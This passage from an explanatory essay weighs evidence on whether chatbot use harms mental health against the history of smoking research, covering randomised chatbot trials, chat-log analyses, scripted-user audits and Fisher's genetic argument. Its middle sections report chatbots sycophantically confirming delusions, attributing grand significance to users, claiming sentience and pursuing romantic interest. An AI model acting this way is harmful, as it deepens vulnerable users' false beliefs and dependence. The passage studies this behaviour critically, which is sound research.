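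Nearly four in five people in the programme kept smoking. The researchers still counted their deaths in the programme's total, because leaving them out would have undone the randomisation. The 15% is therefore the effect of offering people help, and the effect of stopping is probably much larger. People in any of the groups who stopped died at a rate of 6.0 per 1,000 a year, compared with 11.0 for those who did not. But this comparison is observational, like the one among the British doctors, so some of the difference may have other causes.

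The latest follow-up, after 32.5 years, does not really support the European Medical Journal's headline. The usual-care group's overall death rate was 1.05 times that of the others (interval 0.97 to 1.18), which was no longer a significant difference, but its death rate from respiratory diseases other than lung cancer was 1.21 times theirs (1.04 to 1.42). The overall difference may have faded because many people in the usual-care group eventually stopped smoking too.

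### Five minutes a day with ChatGPT

Researchers can assign people to use chatbots, because a few minutes a day carries little obvious risk. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

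The assigned conditions had no significant effect on these outcomes in the revised version of the paper. The original version, from March 2025, reported that people who used a voice chatbot were slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who used a text chatbot. But that analysis adjusted for daily time spent using the chatbot, which the assignment had changed. People with a voice chatbot averaged 5.6 or 6.2 minutes a day, depending on the voice, and people with a text chatbot averaged 4.4 minutes.

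Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can bring confounding back into a randomised trial. Suppose lonely people talk to any chatbot for longer than others do, and voice adds a minute or two for everyone. Among people who talk for six minutes a day, those using text will be lonelier, because only a fairly lonely person would type for that long. Voice will then appear to reduce loneliness even if it doesn't.

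After adjusting for participants' scores at the start, Fang and colleagues also found that people who spent more time with ChatGPT ended up lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher for dependence and problematic use. This is the trial's most alarming result, but it is observational, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes. As in the Character.AI study, a breakup or a lost job during the trial could have caused both the longer conversations and the loneliness.

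In the Lung Health Study, people who stopped smoking lived longer, and so did people randomly assigned to get help quitting, so the two results supported each other. Fang and colleagues could not make the same check because they assigned people to different versions of ChatGPT, not to different amounts of use. The lack of an effect in their experiment therefore neither confirms nor contradicts the idea that heavy use makes people lonely. To test that, researchers would have to assign some people to use a chatbot for five minutes a day and others for an hour.

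The trial also had no group without a chatbot. After four weeks, participants were on average slightly less lonely and spent slightly less time with other people. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is a later analysis of the same 981 people, so it is not an independent replication. It measured whether people would choose a human or an AI for talking about personal issues, before and after the four weeks. Preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only among people assigned personal conversations. Because the topics were randomly assigned, this is better evidence of a causal effect than the link between longer use and loneliness. A shift in preference does not show that people's social lives changed, however, and the assigned conditions had no significant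 effect on how much time they spent with others.

Shi and colleagues also ran two short experiments in which people spent five minutes describing a recent emotional experience to either an AI or another participant. Of those assigned to the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI over a human stranger next time, compared with 45.5% of those assigned to a person. Five minutes was therefore enough to change which partner people said they would choose. But they were choosing between an AI and a stranger, so the result does not show that they would choose an AI over a friend.

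People in these experiments first said whether they wanted an AI or a human partner, and were then randomly assigned one. They rated the AI's support above a human's only if they had wanted the AI. Any trial that assigns companion chatbots to people who never asked for one may therefore underestimate how much comfort the chatbots give to people who seek them out, and how attached those people become.

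### Replika or word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or, as a control, to play word games such as Wordle. Both groups were asked to do this for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days and to upload screenshots as proof. The analysis covered the 155 who finished, 78 with Replika and 77 with the games.

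The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, in satisfaction with their social lives or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. With groups of this size, however, the 95% interval for a difference extends about 0.3 standard deviations either way, so the trial could have detected a large average effect but could easily have missed a small one.

The only difference was in the desire for company, support and someone to talk to. After one week and after two, the Replika users rated this desire at about 1.9 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with about 1.5 for the others. By day 21 the difference was no longer significant. Guingrich and Graziano interpret it as a greater desire to connect with other people, which would be a benefit. But participants were not asked whose company they wanted, and the same answers could mean that they felt more in need of support.

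People who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to say that it had helped their relationships. Guingrich and Graziano give this finding a lot of weight, but it is a correlation within one group, since nobody had assigned people to see the chatbot as human. On a separate questionnaire, these people's social lives were no better or worse than other people's.

Four weeks after the trial, 40 of the 65 people who had played the word games said they had kept playing afterwards, while 14 of the 65 who had used Replika said they had kept using it. This is evidence against the idea that companion chatbots quickly become a habit for anyone who tries them, although six of the 14 were still using Replika when surveyed. The result is weaker evidence about people who download a companion chatbot because they are lonely.

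### Changing how friendly a chatbot is

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) varied a single chatbot trait, called relationship-seeking, much as a pharmacologist varies the dose of a drug. A highly relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences and shows an interest in the user as a friend would, while one with very little of the trait is cold and formal.

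A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of steps, called layers, before it produces the next word. Kirk and colleagues used Llama 3.1, a model that Meta lets anyone download. They collected about 16,000 examples that paired a warm reply with a distant one, and from these computed another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding this vector to the model's numbers at a middle layer makes warm replies more likely, and subtracting it makes distant ones more likely. They multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 before adding it, where 0 leaves the model unaltered and the half values have a milder effect.

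The researchers steered the model rather than instructing it to be warm or distant, because users can talk a chatbot out of its instructions. When they simulated users who asked for a different manner, models that relied on instructions shifted by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, and the steered model by less than 0.25. Steering towards warmth also made the model more sycophantic. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at a setting of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, a somewhat wider range of settings than the participants experienced. Any effect of the friendlier versions could therefore be partly due to sycophancy.

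In the main trial, 2,028 British adults joined and 1,996 had at least one conversation. They talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 1,820 of them finished. Chance also decided whether they discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. In a parallel trial, 1,506 other people had one session and answered questions again about a month later. This table compares the friendly versions (0.5 and 1) with the cold ones (−0.5 and −1) in the four-week trial:

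| Outcome | Friendly minus cold | Change over the four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was (0–100) | +7.4 | Advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was (0–100) | +0.2, not significant | No significant change |
| Feeling that it understood them (0–100) | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with friendly versions |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (0–100) | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with friendly versions |
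| Intention to seek AI companionship (0–100) | +5.8 | Measured at the start and end |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) | Measured at the start and end |
| Social health (standard deviations) | 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) | Measured at the start and end |

People found the friendly chatbots less engaging over the weeks, but felt sadder when the conversations stopped. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can want something more while enjoying it less. Because the study assigned the chatbot versions at random, the differences in how people responded to them are good evidence that a chatbot's manner affects how attached people become.

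The evidence for growing dependence is weaker. Kirk and colleagues measured sadness, which they call separation distress, with a single question, and it rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose the chatbot for good. People can be sorry that something is ending without depending on it. At the end, 44% chose to say goodbye to the chatbot, but they were about as likely to do so with cold versions as with friendly ones. People in the single-session trial were about half as likely to say goodbye, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people between the two trials.

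For 23.0% of people, sadness rose while enjoyment fell. The researchers interpreted this as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less, and called it a sign of dependency. If both measures had risen or fallen at random, about a quarter of people would have shown the same pattern. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a friendly version instead of a cold one, one more showed the pattern. Among people who also discussed personal matters, one more did for every 11. Still, a slight rise in a sadness score is much less serious than the distress people describe when they lose a companion they have talked to for years.

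Attachment was highest at a friendliness setting of 0.5, rather than rising steadily with the dose. It was lower at 1, perhaps because people found so much friendliness from a machine off-putting. The researchers estimated that the typical chatbot released in 2025 would be at about 0.28. A study comparing only the coldest and friendliest versions would have underestimated the effect of the ones in between.

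The results for health are the most precise in any of these trials. The measure of emotional health combined questions on depression, anxiety and well-being, and the measure of social health combined loneliness and contact with other people. If the friendly versions had improved or worsened the average person's emotional health by even a tenth of a standard deviation compared with the cold versions, the trial would almost certainly have shown it. But the trial could not detect a benefit or harm that all the versions shared equally.

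People who discussed personal matters ended the month with very slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics (0.06 standard deviations, interval 0.01 to 0.11). Personal conversations might have made people dwell on their problems, or arguing about politics might have cheered people up. Kirk and colleagues favour the second explanation because people who discussed personal matters for a month did no worse than people who had a single session, but that comparison was not randomised either.

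### Experiments that found less loneliness

These results seem to conflict with the small studies that JCOTS describes, in which chatbots reduced loneliness over days or weeks. Those studies may have measured a shorter-lived effect. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people's mood improved more during conversations with friendly versions than with cold ones, but this advantage shrank over the month, and the health scores showed no corresponding difference. A lonely person could therefore feel better after every conversation without being any less lonely a month later.

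A trial's result also depends on what the chatbot is compared with. Using a chatbot may reduce loneliness more than doing nothing, but no more than playing Wordle if any pleasant daily routine helps. Participants know whether they have a chatbot, so those who expect it to help may report that it did. Kirk and colleagues largely avoided this problem because everyone in their trial had a chatbot.

Benefits and attachment can also occur together. Guingrich and Graziano describe a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues that encouraged 89 of its 149 participants to talk to a chatbot about personal and emotional matters for ten minutes a day. Those 89 grew more attached to the chatbot but not more dependent on it, and they came to enjoy spending time with other people more.

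### How much exposure the trials tested

| | Fang and colleagues | Guingrich and Graziano | Kirk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 981 | 183 | 2,028 |
| Length | 4 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Conversation per person | About 2.5 hours | About 3.5 hours | About 2 to 3 hours |
| Comparison | Other versions of ChatGPT | Word games | Other versions of Llama |

The patient in Pierre and colleagues' case report may well have talked to ChatGPT for longer than this in a single night. The trials tested short daily conversations, which researchers paid most participants to have. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial also had weekly debriefings and a button for reporting harm, which they pressed only for technical problems. The lack of measurable harm from a few minutes a day is reassuring, but it reveals little about the effects of six hours a day, just as a month of smoking one cigarette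 a day would reveal little about the effects of smoking 20 a day for life.

None of the trials could have detected rare harms. Even the largest, by Kirk and colleagues, covered only about 156 person-years. At the rate assumed earlier, one would expect 0.04 first psychotic episodes in that time. Even if the chatbot had made psychosis ten times as likely, there would probably have been no cases in the trial.

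As in Perlis and colleagues' emulated trial, the averages could hide serious harm to a few people. If one person in 50 had become worse by two standard deviations, Kirk and colleagues' average for emotional health would have moved by only 0.04 standard deviations, which is within the interval. Guingrich and Graziano compared the 31 Replika users who were more vulnerable, such as those with low self-esteem or mental health conditions, with the other 47. The more vulnerable users did not report a larger effect on their social lives, but this is weak evidence because the groups were so small.

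Many participants had also used chatbots before, so these trials, like the Character.AI study, could have missed harm that had already happened. Nearly half of those in Fang and colleagues' trial used ChatGPT by text at least a few times a week, and a third of Kirk and colleagues' participants had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the past year. Slower effects may appear in longer trials. One, in the Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction*, is planned to last several months and will test whether using chatbots changes how people see each other.

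### Effects that spread between people

Longer trials would not solve every problem. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that trials on individuals can miss much of what a technology does to a society. In an American experiment, Facebook showed some users a message about which of their friends had voted. The message produced about 60,000 additional votes among the users who saw it and another 280,000 among their friends. Counting only the users who saw it would have missed more than four-fifths of the additional votes.

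The problem also arises when researchers take something away. A teenager who gives up social media for a month still has friends who use it, so the trial does not show what would happen if they all gave it up. The effects of long use also may not reverse in a few weeks. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of long-term smokers who stop for two weeks, become irritable and gain weight. A trial that ended then would seem to show that smoking was good for them. Bak-Coleman's team expects such problems to make trials underestimate the effects of social media more often than overestimate them, and recommends randomising whole groups of connected people where possible.

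How far one person's chatbot use affects other people depends on the harm. A person's delusions or suicidal thoughts do not usually depend on whether the neighbours use ChatGPT, but their loneliness might. If half of a teenager's friends start taking their troubles to a chatbot, they may call less often, and the teenager may become lonelier without ever using one. If they were all in the same trial, some with a chatbot and some without, both groups could become lonelier and the researchers would find no difference between them. Randomising whole schools could reveal the effect.

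There are still good reasons to trust trials of individuals. Randomisation deals with reverse causation and confounding, the main weaknesses of the chatbot surveys and cohort studies. The problems that Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe also affect observational studies, since a survey that compares users with non-users misses harm that has spread to the non-users. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that a trial in which people give up social media for a few weeks can show someone what to expect from a break.

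An expectation that trials underestimate harm is not evidence that the harm exists, and using it to dismiss every trial that finds no effect would make the claim of harm impossible to test. The trials so far make it unlikely that talking to a friendly chatbot for a few minutes a day, rather than a cold one, has much effect on the average adult's mental health within a month. They do not show what happens to people who talk to one for hours every night.

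## Evidence on mechanism from laboratories, autopsies and conversation logs

A cohort study or a trial can show that an exposure harms people without showing how. Evidence on mechanism covers the steps between exposure and harm, such as what smoke does to the lining of the lung, or how a chatbot replies to someone with a delusion. It makes a causal claim more credible and can suggest where to intervene, but it does not measure how often the harm occurs.

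In the early 1930s, Ernest Kennaway's London laboratory isolated benzopyrene, a chemical that causes cancer in animals, from coal tar. Road tar therefore had a credible mechanism for causing cancer about twenty years before cigarettes did. But when Kennaway later studied road workers' death certificates, he found that road tar explained little of the rise in lung cancer.

### Tar, airways and DNA

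After interviewing lung cancer patients, Wynder and Graham worked with Adele Croninger to test cigarette tar on mice. They collected the tar with a smoking machine, dissolved it in acetone and painted it on the backs of 81 mice. In 1953 they reported that 44% of these mice had developed skin cancer, while none of the mice painted with acetone alone had.

Because the researchers decided which mice got the tar, the mice's own habits could not explain the result. The experiment showed that cigarette smoke contains something that can cause cancer, which sceptics could doubt until then. But mouse skin differs from human lung tissue, the doses were large, and animals made to breathe smoke seldom developed tumours like those of smokers. Nobody could use the 44% figure to estimate how many smokers would fall ill.

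In a 1961 report, the pathologist Oscar Auerbach and his colleagues, including Cuyler Hammond, described the airways of 402 men who had died. They read the microscope slides without knowing who had smoked. In smokers, the lining of the airways had often thickened, lost the tiny hairs that clear out dirt, and grown cells with abnormal nuclei. These changes were rare in men who had never smoked and more common the more a man had smoked. Some heavy smokers who had died of causes other than lung cancer had patches that looked like cancer at its earliest stage.

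The autopsies helped explain the long latency of lung cancer because they showed damage building up in people who did not yet have the disease. But this evidence was observational, so it could not rule out confounding.

Evidence at the level of DNA came in 1996, 32 years after the Surgeon General's committee reached its verdict. The body converts benzopyrene, which is also present in cigarette smoke, into a form that binds to DNA. Mikhail Denissenko, Gerd Pfeifer and colleagues exposed human cells to this form and mapped where it attached to the TP53 gene, which normally helps stop damaged cells from multiplying. It attached most strongly at three of the sites where lung tumours often have mutations. This match linked a particular chemical in smoke to a particular type of damage in tumours.

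The committee could therefore conclude that smoking causes lung cancer without knowing the molecular mechanism. Jha describes the biological evidence as consistent with the epidemiology, but holds that only population studies can reliably measure the size of the hazard. By the same reasoning, chatbots could cause psychosis even if researchers cannot fully explain how.

Knowing part of a mechanism can also lead to a remedy that fails. Air holes in cigarette filters diluted the smoke and so reduced the tar, which should have made cigarettes safer if tar causes cancer. But smokers covered the holes, partly because the weaker smoke also gave them less nicotine.

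### Nicotine addiction as a separate claim

Whether smoking is addictive is a separate question from whether it causes cancer, since a substance such as asbestos can cause cancer without being addictive. The 1964 committee was confident that smoking caused lung cancer in men, but it called smoking a habit rather than an addiction because the definitions it followed reserved "addiction" for drugs such as heroin.

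In 1988 the Surgeon General concluded that cigarettes are addictive and that nicotine is the drug responsible. The report's main criteria were compulsive use, an effect on the mind, and evidence that the drug itself leads people to keep using it. Laboratory animals had learned to press levers for nicotine injections, and smokers given nicotine in another form had smoked less. People who stopped smoking had become irritable and had trouble concentrating, and nicotine gum had relieved these symptoms better than gum without nicotine.

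Most of these experiments took hours or weeks, because craving and withdrawal appear quickly. Researchers could also randomise them, which they could not do with decades of smoking. Population figures are harder to interpret. Jha reports that between 2000 and 2015 the share of adults who smoked fell by well over a third in the United States, Britain and Canada, while the number of cigarettes each daily smoker smoked fell by only about a fifth. He attributes the difference largely to addiction. Another possible reason is that light smokers found it easier to quit, which would have raised the average among those who still smoked.

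Dependence on chatbots could likewise be real even if chatbots never cause psychosis or depression. The evidence so far is mostly about attachment, such as the sadness that participants in Kirk and colleagues' study felt when their conversations ended. The study also found a separation between wanting to use a chatbot and liking it, but that finding is only suggestive. Researchers could also isolate nicotine and give it on its own, whereas dependence on a chatbot might come from its flattery, its memory of earlier conversations or its availability at any hour, and each would need its own experiment.

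### From agreement to isolation

The usual explanation of how chatbots might cause or worsen delusions begins with sycophancy. A person mentions a false belief and the chatbot agrees with it. The person becomes surer of the belief and spends more time with the chatbot and less with the friends and relatives who would have disagreed, so the belief goes unchallenged and grows stronger.

Researchers have clearly observed the first step. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them members of a support group. Where the researchers could identify the model, most conversations were with GPT-4o. A language model labelled each message for 28 features, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages had at least one marker of sycophancy,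 and 37.5% attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. One chatbot told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes "multi-billion-dollar IP".

The 70% overstates the problem, because the markers include summarising what the user has just said, which a good therapist also does. There was also no comparison group. The same chatbots may have flattered millions of people without harming them. If so, flattery alone could not explain why these 19 people were harmed.

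The best evidence for the second step concerns ordinary quarrels. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments with 1,604 people. Those randomly assigned sycophantic replies about a conflict with another person became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. This is good evidence that agreement can strengthen a belief, but being slightly too sure that you were right in a quarrel is very different from having a delusion.

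The third step, from agreement to longer use, has weaker support in the logs. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. After the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient, the rest was more than 50% longer. These messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely both to express romantic interest and to keep talking. The chatbots often followed the user's lead, and were 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within three messages of the user doing so.

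Zhang and colleagues and Fang and colleagues found that heavier users spent less time with other people, but neither group could determine whether the heavy use or the withdrawal came first. They also did not ask whether users were seeing less of the people who would have challenged them, as the explanation requires.

SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026) describes a similarly cautious review of the whole field, published in August 2026. A team that included the psychiatrist John Torous found 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots and listed 22 types of harm. The team concluded that it remains unclear how often chatbots are sycophantic and how sycophancy affects users.

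### Tests with scripted and simulated users

Researchers can test the first step much more systematically by sending many chatbots the same messages. This avoids exposing patients to bad replies and keeps the user's side of the conversation similar across chatbots. Three studies in 2026 took this approach. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) describes the first, by Shen and colleagues. The others are *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) and *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026).

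| | Shen and colleagues | Weilnhammer and colleagues | Rein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's side | 79 single messages suggesting psychosis and 79 neutral ones | 30 types of vulnerable user, played by a language model for up to 10 turns | 718 suicide and self-harm conversations written by clinicians, nearly all of one or three turns |
| Chatbots | GPT-5 Auto, GPT-4o and the free version of ChatGPT | 9, the newest being GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1 |
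| Graders | Two clinicians | A language model, checked against clinicians | Three language models, checked against clinicians |
| Measure | How appropriate the reply was | Concerning behaviour, from 1 to 10 | Share of the clinicians' criteria met, weighted by importance |

Shen and colleagues found that the odds of a worse rating were 43 times as high for replies to psychotic messages as for replies to neutral ones with the free version of ChatGPT, and about nine times as high with GPT-5 Auto, a paid version. A ratio of odds can be much larger than the corresponding ratio of frequencies. If 5% of replies to neutral messages were less than fully appropriate, an odds ratio of 43 would mean that about 69% of replies to psychotic messages were, or 14 times as many. An odds ratio of nine would mean about 32%. Either share would be worrying, but a large ratio is unsurprising because a neutral message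 gives a chatbot little opportunity to say anything dangerous.

Weilnhammer and colleagues simulated users by combining five vulnerabilities, such as psychosis and depression, with six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times with each of nine chatbots, making 810 conversations. The chatbots' concerning behaviour was most marked with users who had psychosis or mania, and it increased as conversations went on. A single-message test like Shen and colleagues' would miss that increase.

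They also tested the mechanism by changing a conversation partway through. They replaced the first reply that scored at least 7 on a ten-point scale for concerning behaviour with a safer one, then let the conversation continue. Over the next five turns, the chatbot's replies scored about 0.4 points lower than when the original reply was kept. A bad reply therefore made later bad replies more likely, but the effect was small. Replacing the user's preceding message with a calmer one had a much clearer effect on the chatbot's reply.

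The scores do not represent everyday use, because the researchers had told the simulated users to provoke failures. The larger limitation is that a language model playing a person with psychosis has no beliefs or friendships, so the tests cannot show whether a chatbot would strengthen a real person's beliefs or lead them to lose friends. The tests measure only what the chatbot does, so they leave out the second, third and fourth steps, which all happen to the person.

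Rein and colleagues looked for failures to help as well as harmful replies. The typical chatbot met 94.5% of the criteria for avoiding harmful content, but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation down. Even when chatbots fully recognised a crisis, they left out at least one step the clinicians wanted, such as naming a specific crisis service, 35.3% of the time. Most of the conversations with a missing step still offered some route to human help. In a sample of 200 of them, only 5.5% offered none, which would be about 2% of all the conversations in which the chatbot fully recognised the crisis.

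A high score may not mean a better reply, either. Clinicians' opinions on whether they would send a reply were only weakly related to its score, and the clinicians hardly agreed with one another about which ones they would send. Longer replies also scored higher, though someone in a crisis may not read a long reply. The leading model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, wrote a median of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and it fell from first place to seventh when scores were adjusted for length.

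Most of the conversations were also far shorter than those in the case reports. In a separate study, Rein and colleagues had people try to provoke one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, in 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each. They recorded at least one violation in 18 of the 20, including ten in which the chatbot reinforced delusions. Because the testers were trying to make the model fail, the result shows that long conversations can go wrong, but not how often they do.

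### Whether newer models do better

Newer models generally improved during 2025. Shen and colleagues got better results from GPT-5 Auto than from the free version. Weilnhammer and colleagues found less concerning behaviour in the newer version from every company they could compare except xAI, whose Grok 4 had the worst score of all. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score, 1.02 out of 10 (lower is better), though another Claude model had graded it. When GPT-5 played the user and did the grading, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1.9, still lower than any other model's score in the main test.

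Two versions of GPT-5 scored very differently on OpenAI's own test of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations. The October 2025 version behaved as the company wanted 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the August version. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its new tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly. Those models were bound to score poorly, so the comparison exaggerates the progress. Clinicians provided more convincing evidence. They found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations, and 52% fewer in conversations about suicide and self-harm, although any two clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time.

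The 2026 results are less consistent. In Rein and colleagues' test, Muse Spark 1.3 scored 84.9%, below the 88.4% of the older Muse Spark 1.2, though it scored slightly higher after the adjustment for length. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.6% and its predecessor, Fable 5, scored 69.4%, but only because Fable 5 returned a blank reply 7.5% of the time. In the conversations that both answered, Fable 5 scored 74.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 72.6%. Fable 5 returned blanks in 34.2% of conversations about escalating distress, where users were agitated, but in only 0.8% of those where users were planning suicide. This suggests a filter that reacted more to hostility than to danger.

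Progress may have continued despite these findings. The 2025 comparisons were mostly about harmful replies, and by 2026 most models avoided those in short conversations, which left less to improve. Rein and colleagues' test gives more weight to what a chatbot should add to its replies.

Tests of a model also leave out the product around it, such as its filters, memory and alerts to parents. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, tested ChatGPT for Teens and found failures in five key areas, according to the news article *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026). Another news article, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026), describes a report on alerts to parents, a safeguard that a test of the model alone would miss.

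### What company figures measure

Companies can see how real users talk to their chatbots, which no scripted test can show. In October 2025, OpenAI used such conversations to estimate how many users show signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal planning (0.15% a week) or heightened attachment. It warns that these groups overlap, so their percentages cannot be added, and that the estimates may change substantially as its methods and users change. According to Chakarian, OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use in October 2026.

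Even as counts of people in distress, the figures are uncertain, because an automated system has to pick out a very small group. Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 of every 100,000 users are planning suicide and the system detects 80 of them. If it also wrongly flags 0.07% of the other 99,900, that adds 70 people. The system would then flag 150 people, or 0.15%, but nearly half of them would not be planning suicide, and it would miss 20 people who were. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says it has to accept some false positives.

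The language model used in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* made such errors when it searched the logs of the 19 users. It flagged 81 messages as expressing suicidal thoughts, and the researchers agreed about 69 of them. They agreed about only 82 of the 133 messages it flagged as expressing violent thoughts. Searching the messages of everyone who uses ChatGPT is harder, because such messages are much rarer there.

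Even a perfect count would not show whether ChatGPT had made anyone suicidal, because that depends on how many of the same people would have been planning suicide that week without it. OpenAI would publish the same figure, 0.15%, in each of the following cases. If 0.10% would have been planning suicide without ChatGPT, it is doing great harm. If 0.15% would have been, it is making no difference to the total, and if 0.20% would have been, it is preventing some of these crises.

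Changes in the figure over time would also be hard to interpret. If a new version of ChatGPT responded more kindly, more people might confide in it, and the share of users showing signs of suicidal planning could rise even if fewer users were suicidal. If it answered every mention of suicide with the same telephone number, people might stop mentioning suicide. OpenAI also estimates that its October 2025 update reduced undesirable replies by 65% to 80% in the areas it targeted. This estimate measures ChatGPT's behaviour, and the company did not report whether users' health improved.

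### Linking chat logs to medical records

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford University planned to collect the chat logs of patients with mental illness and compare them with the patients' psychiatric histories and treatment records. López González's article, *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, described the study before it began, so it contains no results. The team includes Joseph Pierre and Karthik Sarma, who reported the case of the woman looking for her dead brother.

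Sarma sets out three possible links between chatbots and psychosis. Heavy use could be a symptom of the illness, it could bring on psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or it could make people already prone to psychosis fall ill sooner or more severely. He illustrates the first with a patient who takes many showers when becoming manic, though the showers do not cause the mania.

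Dated logs could help separate these possibilities. If a patient's records show that he stopped sleeping and began to feel watched in early May, and his messages to ChatGPT increased from 40 a day to 400 in late May, the heavy use cannot have started the episode, though it may have made it worse. If the messages increased first, the chatbot might have contributed, but early symptoms that nobody wrote down might also have caused the increase. With enough patients, the researchers could also check whether patients took longer to recover if their chatbots agreed with their delusions. To find out whether chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well, they would also need the logs of people who never became ill.

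Sarma's more immediate hope is to find patterns in chat logs that predict a crisis, so that companies could restrict access or alert a child's parents. A pattern can help predict a crisis without causing it. A psychiatrist might be able to tell that the patient was becoming manic by counting showers, but limiting the showers would not prevent the mania. Similarly, a sudden increase in messages at night could be a good reason to check on someone even if limiting the messages would do nothing for the illness.

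## Ruling out a hidden common cause

A critic could accept the findings of every tobacco study and still doubt that smoking causes lung cancer, because smokers might have more of something else that causes it. The statistician Ronald Fisher thought this might be their genes. He was hard to dismiss, because he had developed the theory of the randomised experiment and was a leading geneticist.

Tobacco manufacturers paid Fisher as a consultant. Harford (2015), in *Cigarettes, damn cigarettes and statistics*, thinks it just as likely that Fisher's scepticism led to the fees as the reverse. In a 1991 article that *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022) recommends, the epidemiologist Paul Stolley was harsher, writing that Fisher sounded "like a man with an axe to grind" and would not examine the data seriously. Neither opinion shows whether Fisher was right about genes.

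### Fisher's argument

Fisher (1958), in *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, wrote that if A and B occur together, A may cause B, B may cause A, or something else may cause both. For example, Britain had a lot of divorces in years when it imported a lot of apples. Assigning A at random rules out the second and third possibilities. For smoking, Fisher wrote, this would mean forbidding a thousand teenagers to smoke and forcing another thousand to smoke at least 30 cigarettes a day.

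He did not blame the researchers for failing to run such an experiment, but he was unimpressed that nineteen investigations had agreed with Doll and Hill, because he considered them repetitions of the same kind of evidence. He had a point about confounding, since any hidden difference between smokers and non-smokers would probably be present in all the studies.

Fisher then considered whether lung cancer could cause smoking. A tumour develops over many years in slightly inflamed tissue, and people often smoke when something irritates them. He thought smoking might comfort people during the fifteen years before their cancer appeared. But someone who starts smoking at 18 and gets lung cancer at 60 has already smoked for 27 years when that fifteen-year period begins.

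Fisher thought a common cause was more likely. Inbred strains of mice differ in how often they get cancer and which types they get, so genes affect cancer. If genes also affect who smokes, smokers and non-smokers could have different cancer rates even if smoking were harmless.

Fisher supported the second premise with data on twins. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins are no more alike genetically than other brothers and sisters. *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958) reported on male twins in Germany, and *Cancer and Smoking* (1958) added data on twins, mostly female, studied by the London psychiatrist Eliot Slater.

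| | Pairs | Pairs with different smoking habits |
|---|---|---|
| German men, identical | 51 | 12 (24%) |
| German men, fraternal | 31 | 16 (52%) |
| Slater's female twins, identical | 53 | 9 (17%) |
| Slater's female twins, fraternal | 18 | 9 (50%) |

A writer in New Scientist objected that identical twins might copy each other. Fisher replied that some of Slater's identical twins had grown up apart, and only 4 of those 27 pairs differed in their smoking, compared with 5 of the 26 pairs who had grown up together. The numbers are small, but they support his claim that genes influence smoking.

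Both premises were therefore reasonable, but Fisher's conclusion also required that the same genes encourage smoking and cause lung cancer, and that their effects be strong enough to account for a tenfold difference in risk. Fisher had no evidence of this. He said he was proposing an explanation to investigate, not one he had proved.

### The puzzle about inhaling

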